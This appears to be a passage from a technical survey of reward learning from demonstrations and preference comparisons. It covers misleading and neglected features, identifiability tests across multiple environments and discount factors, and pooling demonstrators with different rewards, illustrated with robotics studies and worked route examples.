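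The trajectories came from a trained expert, with between 0 and 100 per cent of its actions replaced by random ones. The trajectory with the higher true reward was always preferred, so the comparisons contained no errors. Tien and colleagues trained a neural network on 52,326 comparisons and then trained a policy on the network's reward. The table compares this policy's success rate with that of a policy trained on the true reward.

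| Task | Network's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did. The learned reward therefore caused the failures, and better policy training would not have fixed them.

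In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort spent, but the reward network also received distractors, such as joint angles and speeds. Speed correlated slightly with reward in the training data, so the network gave it a small positive weight. The policy then folded the arm and spun it much faster than in any training trajectory, which produced a large learned reward despite the small weight. When Tien and colleagues removed all the distractors, performance improved drastically, and it worsened as they left more in.

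Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the misleading feature was a relevant one. Nearly all training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth instead of a short distance between them. The two agree only in front of the face, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head. A list of relevant features is not enough if the data cover only part of each feature's range.

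Itch Scratching failed for another reason. The network received all the information it needed to detect a scratch, but it had to combine the position and force of the contact with the position of the previous one. More data, a larger network and removing distractors did not solve the problem. Adding one feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred improved performance drastically.

Tien and colleagues also tested comparisons from a simulated person who chose according to the Bradley–Terry rule and gave wrong answers less than 3 per cent of the time. The learned rewards still predicted new comparisons accurately, but the policies became much worse. In the Feeding task, the reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward on the training trajectories than the reward learned from perfect answers (EPIC distances of 0.136 and 0.165), so a check on similar data would have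 favoured it. On the states that the policies visited during their own training, however, it was farther from the true reward (0.164, compared with 0.130 for the reward learned from perfect answers).

Hiding the food from the network cut success from 97 to 4 per cent in a version of Feeding where the network otherwise did well. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so the network needed that information to infer the reward, but the robot didn't need it to do the task. Without the food, the network put too much weight on the distance to the mouth and on irrelevant joint movements.

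Two obvious remedies failed. Penalising policies for straying from the training data made performance worse, because the policies exploited the penalty as well. Success rates stayed low after 50 rounds of collecting new comparisons, with ten new trajectories from the current policy in each round.

Better-chosen comparisons may help more. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks with misleading features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. The water is still when the agent stops at the goal, but also when it stops anywhere else. Their method chooses the trajectories whose rank would be most informative and sorts them into a complete order. In a task with lava, it raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7, mainly because fewer runs learned the wrong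 goal. The statistical evidence is modest, with five runs per task. Two other methods of choosing comparisons were often no better than the baseline.

### Asking for reasons

If two features always vary together, more data of the same kind cannot separate them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". In its simulated tasks, a robot must handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always has the same colour during training, and the test swaps the colours. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space of learned features. Training then requires the part of the reward along that direction to explain the preference, and keeps the rest of the reward about equal for the two trajectories being compared.

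In a cube-pulling task with camera images as input, a network trained on comparisons without stated reasons was right every time on the original colours but only 5 per cent of the time on the swapped ones. Training on four tasks together raised accuracy on the swapped colours to 59 per cent, because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so colour no longer predicted the answer across all four. Adding reasons raised it to 98 per cent. These reasons were synthetic and always correct, whereas people may give vague or mistaken ones.

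In reward models for chatbots, properties such as response length and style can influence the learned reward without affecting the true one, according to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026).

A similar idea works for demonstrations. In *Masked IRL* by Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), a language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and lists which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training then penalises the reward for changing when any of the other numbers change. The method performed up to 15 per cent better than earlier language-based methods, with up to 4.7 times less data. If the language model leaves out a relevant feature, though, the penalty reduces the reward's dependence on it, so a feature that was only correlated with others in the data becomes a missing one.

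### Finding features that demonstrations left open

Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about a nearby laptop. The distance to the laptop then varies between demonstrations, just as it would if the person didn't care about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe such a demonstrator by

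P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ)),

where φᵢ(τ) is the count of feature i along trajectory τ, θᵢ is its true weight and βᵢ is the attention the demonstrator pays to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behaviour. Even unlimited demonstrations therefore can't distinguish indifference, with θᵢ = 0, from inattention, with βᵢ = 0.

Their method looks for features that the demonstrator may not have paid attention to. A language model first removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. The method then measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations, compares this with the variance simulated demonstrators produce when they optimise the feature and when they ignore it, and picks the set of ignored features that best explains the variances. The robot names the features it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on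 them. The final fit assumes that the demonstrator paid high attention to the named features in the new demonstrations and to all other features in the old ones.

Merker and colleagues first tested this on a simulated arm carrying coffee, with four relevant features: the distances to a laptop, a person and the table, and the tilt of the cup. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five targeted ones. When the neglected feature was the laptop, the person or the tilt, the method recovered the reward faster than asking about random features did, and ended with a better reward. Neglecting the table did little harm, because trajectories that were good in the other respects tended to stay close to the table. The simulated demonstrators followed the formula above, so these results show that the method works when its assumptions hold.

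They then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm. Each person gave one set of demonstrations without guidance, one after watching the robot's current behaviour, and one after an explanation that named the neglected feature. They combined each set with the same initial demonstrations, learned a reward from them, and measured the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest. The true reward rose by 0.021 with the explanation, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after watching the robot.

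The improvement is small and depends on how the method weights the demonstrations. When the method assumed equal attention to all features, the result after an explanation was a fall of 0.017. When it applied the special weighting to all three kinds of demonstration, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The main benefit of the explanation may be that it justifies the weighting, because researchers then know which feature people were attending to. The explanation did not significantly reduce reported workload, and people did not clearly prefer it.

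A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the additional demonstrations with comparisons. The robot now uses the diagnosis to set its initial beliefs about the weights. It keeps the estimates for well-demonstrated features, discards those for neglected features, and assumes that the weights on irrelevant features are close to 0. It then chooses the pairs of trajectories whose comparison should be most informative. These pairs differ mostly in the neglected features, because the weights on those features are the most uncertain.

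In two simulated scenes, Merker and colleagues compared this with a standard method that starts from the demonstrations as they are. Its average advantage was 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8 per cent, after four questions. When it misclassified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started from a worse reward.

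Telling the simulated person to consider only the neglected feature helped at first, but when there was just one such feature, performance later declined. Answers about the laptop alone show that the robot should avoid it, but not how much detour or tilt is acceptable in return.

In a second study with 12 people, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward after ten questions, and the two together worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. Participants rated the physical demand of answering comparisons at 3.8 on a 100-point scale, while participants in the earlier study rated guiding the arm at 31.7.

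Neither study tested the diagnosis on people. In the first, the explanation always named the right feature. In the second, the robot received the correct list of neglected features, and the initial demonstrations came from a simulation. The studies show how useful a correct diagnosis is, but not how often variance in human demonstrations leads to one.

### Does low variance mean that a feature was optimised?

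The idea that consistent features are the important ones is common in robotics, and *Shades of Success* (2026), on judging how well robots handle objects, still relies on it. It works when all three routes are open, because the variance in mud cells per trip then makes the two travellers easy to tell apart. The variance is about 0.009 for the soft-optimal traveller and about 1.0 for a traveller who dislikes grass but ignores mud, since this second traveller takes A and C equally often.

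If A and B are the only routes, every trip has zero mud cells, so the variance is 0 for both travellers. References simulated on the same two routes would also be 0 with or without attention to mud, so the test could not tell the two cases apart. References from a more varied environment would make mud look carefully optimised, and the robot would not ask about it. Merker and colleagues include features that stay constant during training among the causes of poor supervision, but their test checks for high variance, and these features produce low variance.

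Low variance can also arise by chance when there are few demonstrations. *K-VIL* (2022), a method that learns geometric constraints from videos, found an unnecessary constraint in two tasks after three demonstrations. A fourth demonstration removed it.

High variance in a feature is also an unreliable sign that the demonstrator didn't care about it. In *Learning Context-Adaptive Task Constraints for Robotic Manipulation* (2020), a two-armed robot started each demonstration in a different pose and ended them all in the same one. The position of each arm varied widely at first, so the method gave it a low weight early in the task and a higher one later. The early variance came from the researchers' choice of starting poses, so it was not evidence of what the demonstrator cared about.

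The first study by Merker and colleagues tests more directly whether attention reduces variance, because they told people which feature to attend to. With this guidance, people's distances from the named object varied more. The standard deviation rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with the explanation for distance to the person, and from 0.062 to 0.137 for distance to the laptop. Some participants tried to show a safe working distance, while others stayed as far away as possible. The standard deviations describe differences between people's averages, so one person's demonstrations could still be consistent. But a robot that pooled demonstrations from several people could wrongly infer from these differences that people had ignored the feature.

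There is also a statistical reason to be cautious about using variance to find gaps in the data. If the traveller is soft-optimal and attends to everything, the variance of a feature count is exactly the information that one trip provides about that feature's weight, with the other weights held fixed. The data then determine the weight best for a feature that varies a lot, and high variance is good evidence that the weight is small. High variance suggests a gap in the data only if inattention is a serious possibility. Conversely, ten trips by the real traveller would almost certainly show zero variance for mud, but they would put no limit on how bad mud is.

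### Features that are not on the list

Checking the variance of each feature requires a list of features. If the traveller also avoids steep ground and the map has no feature for slope, there is no variance to compute and no feature to ask about. The language model only removes features from the list, so it doesn't solve this problem. It is even instructed to reject a feature when it's unclear whether that feature matters.

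Noticing a missing feature requires checking how well the whole feature list explains the person's behaviour. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) estimate the reward weights together with a single number, β, for how closely the person seems to follow the modelled reward. A β of 0 means the person acts at random, and a large β means they choose almost perfectly. For example, someone keeps pushing a robot's arm down so that it carries cups closer to the table, but the robot has no feature for height above the table. The pushes look unlikely under every available set of weights, so the estimate of β is low, and the robot should not draw strong conclusions from them.

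The robot can then ask for the missing feature, as it does in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) when β falls below a threshold. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes how the person can answer without defining the feature. The person guides the robot from situations where the feature is strong to situations where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. The robot learns the feature from these movements and adds it to the reward. This method needed less data and generalised better than learning a whole new reward from demonstrations.

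A low β can also mean the person is careless, and a missing feature doesn't always lower β. Suppose the observer uses the merged map with the off-road weight fixed at −1 and estimates only β. If A and B are the only routes, the map explains the traveller's choices perfectly and β is 1. If C is also open, the map predicts B and C wrongly, but the estimate of β rises to 1.34, because the traveller's avoidance of mud looks like a stronger dislike of everything off-road. A low β reveals missing features that make behaviour look random, but not those that make it look more consistent than it is.

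Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that the existing features may explain a person's input fairly well even when the person wants something else. A longer list of features makes this more likely because it offers more ways to explain any single demonstration. They expect that only much more, and more varied, input can eventually rule out all the wrong explanations.

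## Adding environments, discount factors and demonstrators

More demonstrations in the same environment improve the estimate of a single policy, but many rewards fit that policy. Observing the demonstrator in a second environment, or under a second discount factor, gives a second policy. If the demonstrator's reward is the same in both settings, only rewards that fit both policies remain.

In the example of the trip to the town, the log odds of going by the inn are 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 when γ = 0.9. Both the true rewards and the shaped ones, which give −9 for going to the inn and 12 for leaving it, fit this. Suppose the observer also watches a less patient traveller with the same rewards and γ = 0.8. The detour is now worth 1.6, so the log odds fall to 0.6. The discount factor affects only the step from the inn to the town. Reducing that step's weight by 0.1 lowered the log odds by 0.2, so the step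 must be worth 0.2/0.1 = 2. Under the shaped rewards, the log odds would have fallen to −0.4. Skalse and Abate proved that a change of discount factor can make a learned reward fail, and for the same reason an observer can use such a change to work out which reward is right.

### Environments the observer can design

Amin and Singh first consider an observer who can choose every transition probability. The agent always acts optimally, and its reward depends only on the state. Their procedure begins by finding the best and worst states. It pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one for ever or switch to the other, which reveals the one it prefers. With d states, a single environment can test d/2 pairs, so each environment halves the list of candidates for the best state.

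The procedure then places every other state on the scale between the worst and the best. In each state, the agent can stay put or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. For example, a traveller standing on grass could stay there for −1 per step, or gamble between mud at −3 and road at 0. The gamble is better when −3α is above −1, so the traveller accepts it when α is below 1/3. Each environment halves the range of possible thresholds, so after seven environments the observer knows the threshold to within 1/128. The same environments test all the states at once, so the number needed to get every reward within ε grows only with log(d/ε). Only the scale of the rewards and an added constant remain undetermined.

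Real observers can usually change only a few things, such as the walls of a maze, so Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for them. After each observation, the observer picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of the remaining rewards, whatever the agent does there. In about 4.6n environments, this rule eliminates at least 99 per cent of the volume that the best possible strategy can guarantee to eliminate in n environments.

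They tested an approximate version on ten-by-ten mazes in which one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They measured error as the largest mistake about any cell's reward. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5 even for the best of 100 random mazes and the best settings of the algorithm. After 25 mazes, it was 0.97 when the mazes were chosen at random and 0.27 when they were chosen by the greedy rule. An error near 1 is still serious because a cell with a reward of 1 can appear to have none.

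### The rank test for two demonstrators

Identifying the reward of a strict maximiser takes many environments, because its behaviour in each environment gives only inequalities that the reward must satisfy. A soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour gives equations, and Cao and colleagues show that two environments are then typically enough. The demonstrators, often called experts in this literature, can be two people with the same reward or one person before and after a change such as roadworks.

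The formula for one demonstrator, r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], must hold in each environment, with that environment's own policy, value function, discount factor and transition probabilities. Setting the two versions equal eliminates the reward:

v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] − v₂(s) + γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] = λ log(π₂(a | s)/π₁(a | s)).

The observer knows the right-hand side. There is one such equation for every state and action, and the unknowns are the 2|S| values of v₁ and v₂, where |S| is the number of states. Once the observer knows v₁, the formula gives the reward.

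One direction always stays free. Adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ₁) to v₁ and c/(1 − γ₂) to v₂, and these changes cancel in every equation. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equations allow only such constant changes, and prove that the reward is then unique up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this definition into a test that a computer can run. Let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. For each action, write the block

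[ I − γ₁T₁(a)   I − γ₂T₂(a) ]

and stack the blocks for all actions. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. With three demonstrators, a similar matrix must have rank 3|S| − 1.

The test uses only the environments and discount factors, so an observer can run it before collecting any demonstrations. The published pseudocode for computing the reward has two errors. Its last line reverses the signs of the value terms, and it calls for the inverse of a matrix that has none, because the reward is determined only up to a constant. Using a pseudo-inverse fixes the second error.

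In 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as the test requires. The test also succeeded on a 100-cell grid where the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell 40 per cent of the time in one environment and 20 per cent in the other. Two environments are therefore often different enough to pass the test if their transitions are unrelated or differ only in noise.

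### Two discount factors in one environment

If only the discount factor changes, the test reduces to the earlier condition for rewards that depend only on the state, which requires the stacked differences between the actions' transition matrices to have rank |S| − 1. A second discount factor therefore removes the need to assume that the reward depends only on the state.

The two villages meet the condition. As before, staying in X is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, with no deadline and λ = 1. A traveller with γ = 0.9 stays in X with probability 0.844 and moves from Y to X with probability 0.665. For a traveller with γ = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.794 and 0.586. Let D be how much more the patient traveller values being in X than being in Y, and let d be the same difference for the impatient one. Both travellers must imply the same difference in reward between staying in X and leaving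 it, so

1.686 − 0.9D = 1.348 − 0.5d,

where 1.686 and 1.348 are the log odds of staying in X. They must also imply the same difference in reward between staying in X and staying in Y, which gives

0.924 + 0.1D = 0.652 + 0.5d,

where 0.924 and 0.652 are the differences between the logarithms of the two staying probabilities. The solution is D = 0.76 and d = 0.70. Putting D back into the first formula makes staying in X worth 1 more than each of the other three actions, which is correct. Without the second traveller, the observer needed a deadline to learn this.

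The condition fails if the traveller can't stay in either village and can only choose between two roads to the other one. Both actions then have the same transition matrix, so the difference between the matrices is zero. We then can't learn how the villages compare by observing travellers, whatever their discount factors.

The observer must also know both discount factors. Magnac and Thesmar showed that behaviour alone doesn't reveal them, and an error in one can greatly distort the inferred reward. In the inn example, an observer who believed the second traveller's discount factor was 0.85 would divide the fall of 0.2 by 0.05 and conclude that the step from the inn was worth 4.

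Demonstrations under two discount factors can be enough to predict behaviour under a third, even when they don't identify the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that they are enough if the transition matrix of at least one action commutes with those of all the others. An action that always leaves the state unchanged meets this condition, because its matrix is the identity. Prediction can also succeed without this condition, but it doesn't always. In a counterexample with three states and two actions, some rewards explain the behaviour under two discount factors but predict the wrong behaviour under any third.

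### Things the agent cannot influence

Some parts of a reward stay hidden however many demonstrators there are. If the state includes the weather, for example, a traveller who gets an extra reward of 5 on every sunny day makes the same choices as one who doesn't care about the weather. The paper proves that whenever a variable's next value depends only on its present value, an observer can't identify the reward up to a single constant, because each value of the variable can have its own constant. This holds even if the weather follows different probabilities in each environment.

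For many uses the missing constants don't matter, as long as the observed environments determine behaviour in one particular new environment. They do so exactly when watching another demonstrator there would not narrow down the reward any further. Equivalently, adding the new environment must raise the matrix's rank by exactly |S|, which is just enough to determine the new value function.

The researchers tried this on a grid where the wind pushes the agent one extra step in a random direction. Four demonstrators, each with a different distribution of winds, were enough to predict optimal behaviour under new distributions, but not to identify the reward. The prediction would no longer be reliable if the agent could choose its wind, for example by moving to a calmer valley, because optimal behaviour would then depend on the unobserved constants.

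Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of d linearly independent features can remove this freedom. The matrix in the rank test then also includes the feature values. If some weighted sum of the features is the same everywhere, the required rank is 2|S| + d − 1. If no weighted sum is, a rank of 2|S| + d identifies the reward exactly, including the constant.

The paper applies this to a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest as outside factors change its productivity. With 400 states, identification up to a constant would require a rank of 799, but two environments with different productivity risks gave only 552. The researchers then assumed that the reward depends on three quantities: output, remaining capital and new investment. The rank rose to 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, and this identified the three weights exactly.

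An owner who enjoys productive years for more than their extra output would invest the same way as one who doesn't, but the three features can't represent that enjoyment. Leaving it out doesn't affect predictions of investment, but it can affect predictions of whether the owner would pay to move to a more productive industry.

### When the transition probabilities are estimates

A slight change in a matrix's entries can change its rank, so the test is unreliable on estimated probabilities. Suppose the chance of sun tomorrow is 0.7 whatever the traveller does today, but the records happen to show 0.71 after one action and 0.68 after the other. The true transition matrices are identical, so two discount factors can't reveal how the traveller values sun. The estimated matrices differ, so the test wrongly indicates that they can. Solving the equations would then involve dividing by 0.03, which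 would turn an error of 0.1 in the log odds into an error of more than 3 in the values.

The paper therefore replaces the rank with a margin. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it responds in different directions, and the free constant always makes the smallest one zero when the probabilities are exact. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the true environments pass the test whenever the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds

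ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂),

where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions and a larger discount factor of 0.9, the second smallest singular value has to exceed about 2.5ε.

For 100 states and four actions, the paper's bound requires about 450 million sampled transitions per action to guarantee an ε of 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. This is the worst case, and a real environment with few possible next states may need far fewer. Cao and colleagues note that passing the test by a small margin isn't enough, because the equations must also be well conditioned, meaning that the largest singular value is not too many times the second smallest. Otherwise, errors in the estimated policies lead to large errors in the recovered reward.

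### Environments and feature differences

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a new environment is useful if its trajectories differ in feature counts in ways that those in earlier environments didn't. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) state this as a theorem in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. If a second environment adds a direction to the span of feature differences from the first, some wrong set of weights satisfies every judgment that anyone could collect in the first environment but violates one from the second.

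The proof constructs such weights by starting from the true weights and moving far enough in a direction that is perpendicular to everything in the first span but not to everything in the second. In the route example, let A and B be open in the first environment, and A and C in the second. The first span consists of the multiples of (2, −2, 0), the difference between A and B. The second contains (2, 0, −2), the difference between A and C. The direction (−1, −1, 2) is perpendicular to the first span, and adding twice this vector to the true weights (0, −1, −3) gives (−2, −3, 1). These weights still make A better than B by 2, but they make C better than A by 6. Trips on A and B alone therefore can't rule out these weights, which describe a traveller who enjoys mud.

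Larian and colleagues also computed which weights fit the optimal behaviour in 200 small grids with two kinds of cell. Some layouts left a narrow range of weights and others a wide one. This is mostly because how tightly a strict maximiser's inequalities constrain the weights depends on the layout. The span can't explain most of the variation, since with two features any two differences that aren't parallel span all directions. A full span is therefore enough to identify the weights of a soft-optimal demonstrator, but not those of a strict one.

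Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), is for a teacher who knows the true weights and wants to convey them to a learner using few questions. It first lists every distinct constraint on the weights that feedback could provide in any training environment. Then it repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most constraints not yet covered, until the chosen environments cover the whole list. Within those environments, it picks individual pieces of feedback in the same greedy way. Amin and Singh's greedy rule is for observers who don't know the reward. They can't use HSCOT directly, because the true weights determine the direction of each constraint.

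The experiments used 50 environments in each of two domains, a six-by-six grid and a maze with lava, and held out ten of them for testing. They compared HSCOT with the same number of randomly drawn pieces of feedback from across the environments, and measured regret, the true return lost by following the learned reward. HSCOT had zero regret on the held-out grids and close to zero in the held-out lava mazes, while random feedback left clearly higher regret in the grids and some in the mazes. HSCOT also used somewhat fewer environments, for example an average of 4.3 against 5.2 when teaching by demonstration in the grids.

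HSCOT covered all the constraints and random feedback covered only a small fraction, but this result was almost guaranteed because HSCOT runs until it has covered everything. The held-out regret is better evidence for choosing environments and questions carefully. The experiment didn't include a learner taught in just one environment, though, so it doesn't measure how much the additional environments contributed. All feedback was free of errors, and the learner always had the right features.

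### The routes in two environments

With the wrong features, a second environment can look useless even when it is the most informative one available. Suppose the observer watches the soft-optimal traveller choose between A and B in one town, taking A on 88.1 per cent of trips, and between A and C in another, taking A on 99.8 per cent.

| | A and B open | A and C open | Both towns together |
|---|---|---|---|
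| Free directions with road, grass and mud | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Free directions with road and off-road | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted off-road weight, with road at 0 | −1 | −3 | −1.37 |

With three kinds of ground, the first town shows that road is worth 1 more than grass, and the second that road is worth 3 more than mud. Together they leave only the constant undetermined. If grass and mud are merged, both towns give the same difference, (2, −2), so the second adds nothing to the rank. HSCOT would remove that direction as a duplicate, leaving no reason to visit the second town. Any method that chooses environments by the directions they cover has this weakness, which is another reason to compute the rank for the finest feature map available.

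The merged map fits each town perfectly on its own. The fault appears only when we compare the estimated rewards for off-road ground, which are −1 in one town and −3 in the other. Pooling an equal number of trips from both towns hides the fault again. The pooled fit gives −1.37 and predicts that the traveller takes A on 94 per cent of trips in each town, which is wrong for both. Fitting each environment separately before combining them is therefore worthwhile.

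This check needs little data. In 100 trips per town, the traveller would take B about 12 times in the first town and would probably never take C in the second. The estimate for the second town would then diverge to minus infinity, but the disagreement would still be clear. If the two detours were equally popular, the chance that all 12 came from the first town would be about 1 in 5,800.

Disagreement shows that something is wrong with the model, though not necessarily the feature map. The second town's travellers might dislike off-road ground just as much but choose more consistently, with λ = 1/3 instead of 1, which would produce exactly the same trips. A third town with only B and C open would distinguish the two explanations. If mud is worse than grass, travellers take B about 98 per cent of the time. If the travellers differ only in consistency, B and C are equally good and each gets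 half the trips.

Agreement between environments is weaker evidence than disagreement. If the detours in two towns are all grass, both towns would give −1 and we would learn nothing about mud. For a comparison to help, the environments have to differ in the mix of situations that the feature map treats as the same.

A strict maximiser's choices in these two towns wouldn't reveal the fault, since taking A every time is consistent with any dislike of off-road ground. The observer would need to see a choice between B and D, the route with two road cells and two mud cells. The traveller takes B, which has more off-road ground than D, although choosing A over B suggested that off-road ground is no better than road. The only weights on the merged map that fit both choices give road and off-road ground the same reward. When adding an environment leaves only a constant reward, the features are a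 likely cause.

### Pooling people with different rewards

The demonstrators so far have all shared one reward, but commuters differ in how much they care about speed, cost and crowding, and each visits only part of a city. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) pools data from such commuters to predict how each would react to a change such as a train line closing. They all act in the same environment, so pooling fills gaps in the data about each person but doesn't determine the one number per state that soft-optimal behaviour leaves free.

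A separate assumption fixes those numbers. In each state, a known weighted average of the rewards for the available actions must equal a known value, which is the same for everyone. The economists' anchor is the special case in which one action gets all the weight. As with that anchor, a false value doesn't worsen the fit but can make predictions wrong for the period after the line closes.

The other main assumption is that a table of people's choices has low rank. The table has one row per person, and each row lists that person's log odds of choosing each action over a fixed reference action in each state. Low rank means that every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. Suppose one commuter's log odds of taking the train over the bus are 2 at the first junction and 1 at the second. Another commuter's are 1 at the first junction and unobserved at the second. If the table has rank 1,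 the missing entry must be 0.5.

Tran and colleagues apply the assumption to choices because this makes the reward easy to compute from them and lets observers check the assumption against the choices they see. The assumption is only an approximation, even if everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same few features, because soft-optimal log odds don't depend linearly on the reward.

Missing entries can be filled in only if the observed ones constrain them. The coverage condition requires every error that the low-rank estimation could plausibly make in the table to change at least one entry for a person and state in the data. For the condition to hold, the people who visit each state must differ enough to represent all the basic patterns, though this is not always sufficient. A thousand visitors with identical tastes would not be enough. Tran and colleagues give an example with two people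 and two states in which the condition holds even though one person never visits one of the states.

Under these assumptions, they prove that the error in the log odds shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of observations, and that the loss in a new environment shrinks with it. The bound worsens proportionally as coverage weakens. The proof covers finite environments with known transition probabilities. The experiments use a shortcut that solves the slow part once per basic pattern instead of once per person, and the theorem doesn't cover the error this introduces.

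The experiments simulated navigation through four rooms, driving on a highway and a recommender system whose users tire of repeated topics. The table shows results for 128 simulated people who made 500 decisions each. It gives the correlation between learned and true rewards in states where a person had not been observed but others had.

| Method | Highway | Four rooms | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
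| Low-rank pooling | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| A separate fit for each person | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Four clusters of people | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Pooling was also between 4 and 13 times faster than the separate fits. The researchers also tested whether coverage was responsible for the accuracy. They deleted observations of the people who contributed most to one basic pattern in certain states, and deleted the same number elsewhere without regard to pattern. The targeted deletions increased the error more, and almost all of the increase was in the targeted pattern.

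The researchers then changed what the recommender suggested so that users moved into situations they had rarely been in before. For every additional 10 per cent of time spent in unfamiliar situations, the return of policies from two methods that fit each person separately fell by about 17 percentage points. With pooling, the return did not clearly decline.

These tests favour the method. The simulated people's preferences varied along only four dimensions, so a common structure was likely to exist. The correlations also used true rewards normalised in the same way as the learned ones, so they couldn't reveal a wrong normalisation. The method has not yet been tried on real behaviour, where low rank can hide differences much as a small feature map does. For example, if the second commuter uses a wheelchair and the station at the second junction has only stairs, the true log odds there are far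 below 0.5, but the method will still fill in 0.5 unless the data include other wheelchair users at that junction.

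## What comparisons reveal

Demonstrations show only what people chose from the options available at the time. If a commuter always takes the best available route, and A is the best, their trips won't show whether they prefer B or C while A is open. With comparisons, the observer picks the options and can ask about any two trajectories, including ones that nobody would take.

### Fragments and whole trips

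Skalse and colleagues work out what comparisons determine about the reward function when the observer repeats every question often enough to know the exact probability of each answer. The result depends on whether the observer shows whole trajectories from a starting state or fragments, which are stretches of consecutive steps of any length, even zero. It also depends on whether the person answering follows the Bradley–Terry rule or always names the option with the higher return.

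| The person compares | Answers | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | Bradley–Terry | Rewards of transitions that can't happen |
| Whole trajectories | Bradley–Terry | Rewards of transitions that the agent can't reach, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Fragments | always the better one | At least the scale and the impossible transitions; at most any change that preserves the order of single rewards and keeps 0 at 0 |
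| Whole trajectories | always the better one | At least the scale, the unreachable transitions and the shaping above |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories | always the better one | Exactly the scale, the unreachable transitions and the shaping above |

The trip to the town shows the difference between the first two rows. With γ = 0.9, a person prefers the detour by the inn to the direct trip 69 per cent of the time, under both the true rewards (0 for going to the inn, then 2) and the shaped ones (−9, then 12). Comparing fragments distinguishes the two sets of rewards. A person with the true rewards prefers the step from the inn to the town over the direct trip 73 per cent of the time, while a person with the shaped rewards almost always prefers it. The observer can also ask the person to compare that step with no step, which has a return of 0. If the person prefers the step 88 per cent of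 the time, its reward is 2.

Comparing whole trips of different lengths can determine the constant that the soft-optimal traveller's choices left unknown. Under the true weights, a person prefers route A to the two-cell mud shortcut more than 99 per cent of the time. Under the weights −3, −4 and −6, which fit all the four-cell routes, the person prefers route A 27 per cent of the time.

Comparisons also show how a person values each outcome of a random action. On the slippery grid, no behaviour could distinguish a reward of 1 for every move to the right from a reward of −1 for a straight move and 2 for a diagonal one. A person comparing the two moves would have no preference under the first reward and would prefer the diagonal move 95 per cent of the time under the second. The theorem showing that transfer to new transition probabilities is unreliable depends on this kind of redistribution,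 which Bradley–Terry comparisons rule out for every transition they cover. The only remaining ambiguity is shaping, which doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, whatever the transition probabilities. A reward learned from such comparisons is therefore safe to use when the floor dries, as long as the discount factor stays the same and the robot can't make any move that was impossible before.

### Why mistakes are informative

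A person who sometimes gives the wrong answer reveals more than one who never does. If a person always names the better route, the observer learns that A beats B and B beats C, and asking again adds nothing. If the person's choices instead follow the Bradley–Terry rule, the log odds of picking the better route equal the difference in reward. Picking A over B 88 per cent of the time and B over C 98 per cent of the time therefore implies differences of about 2 and 4.

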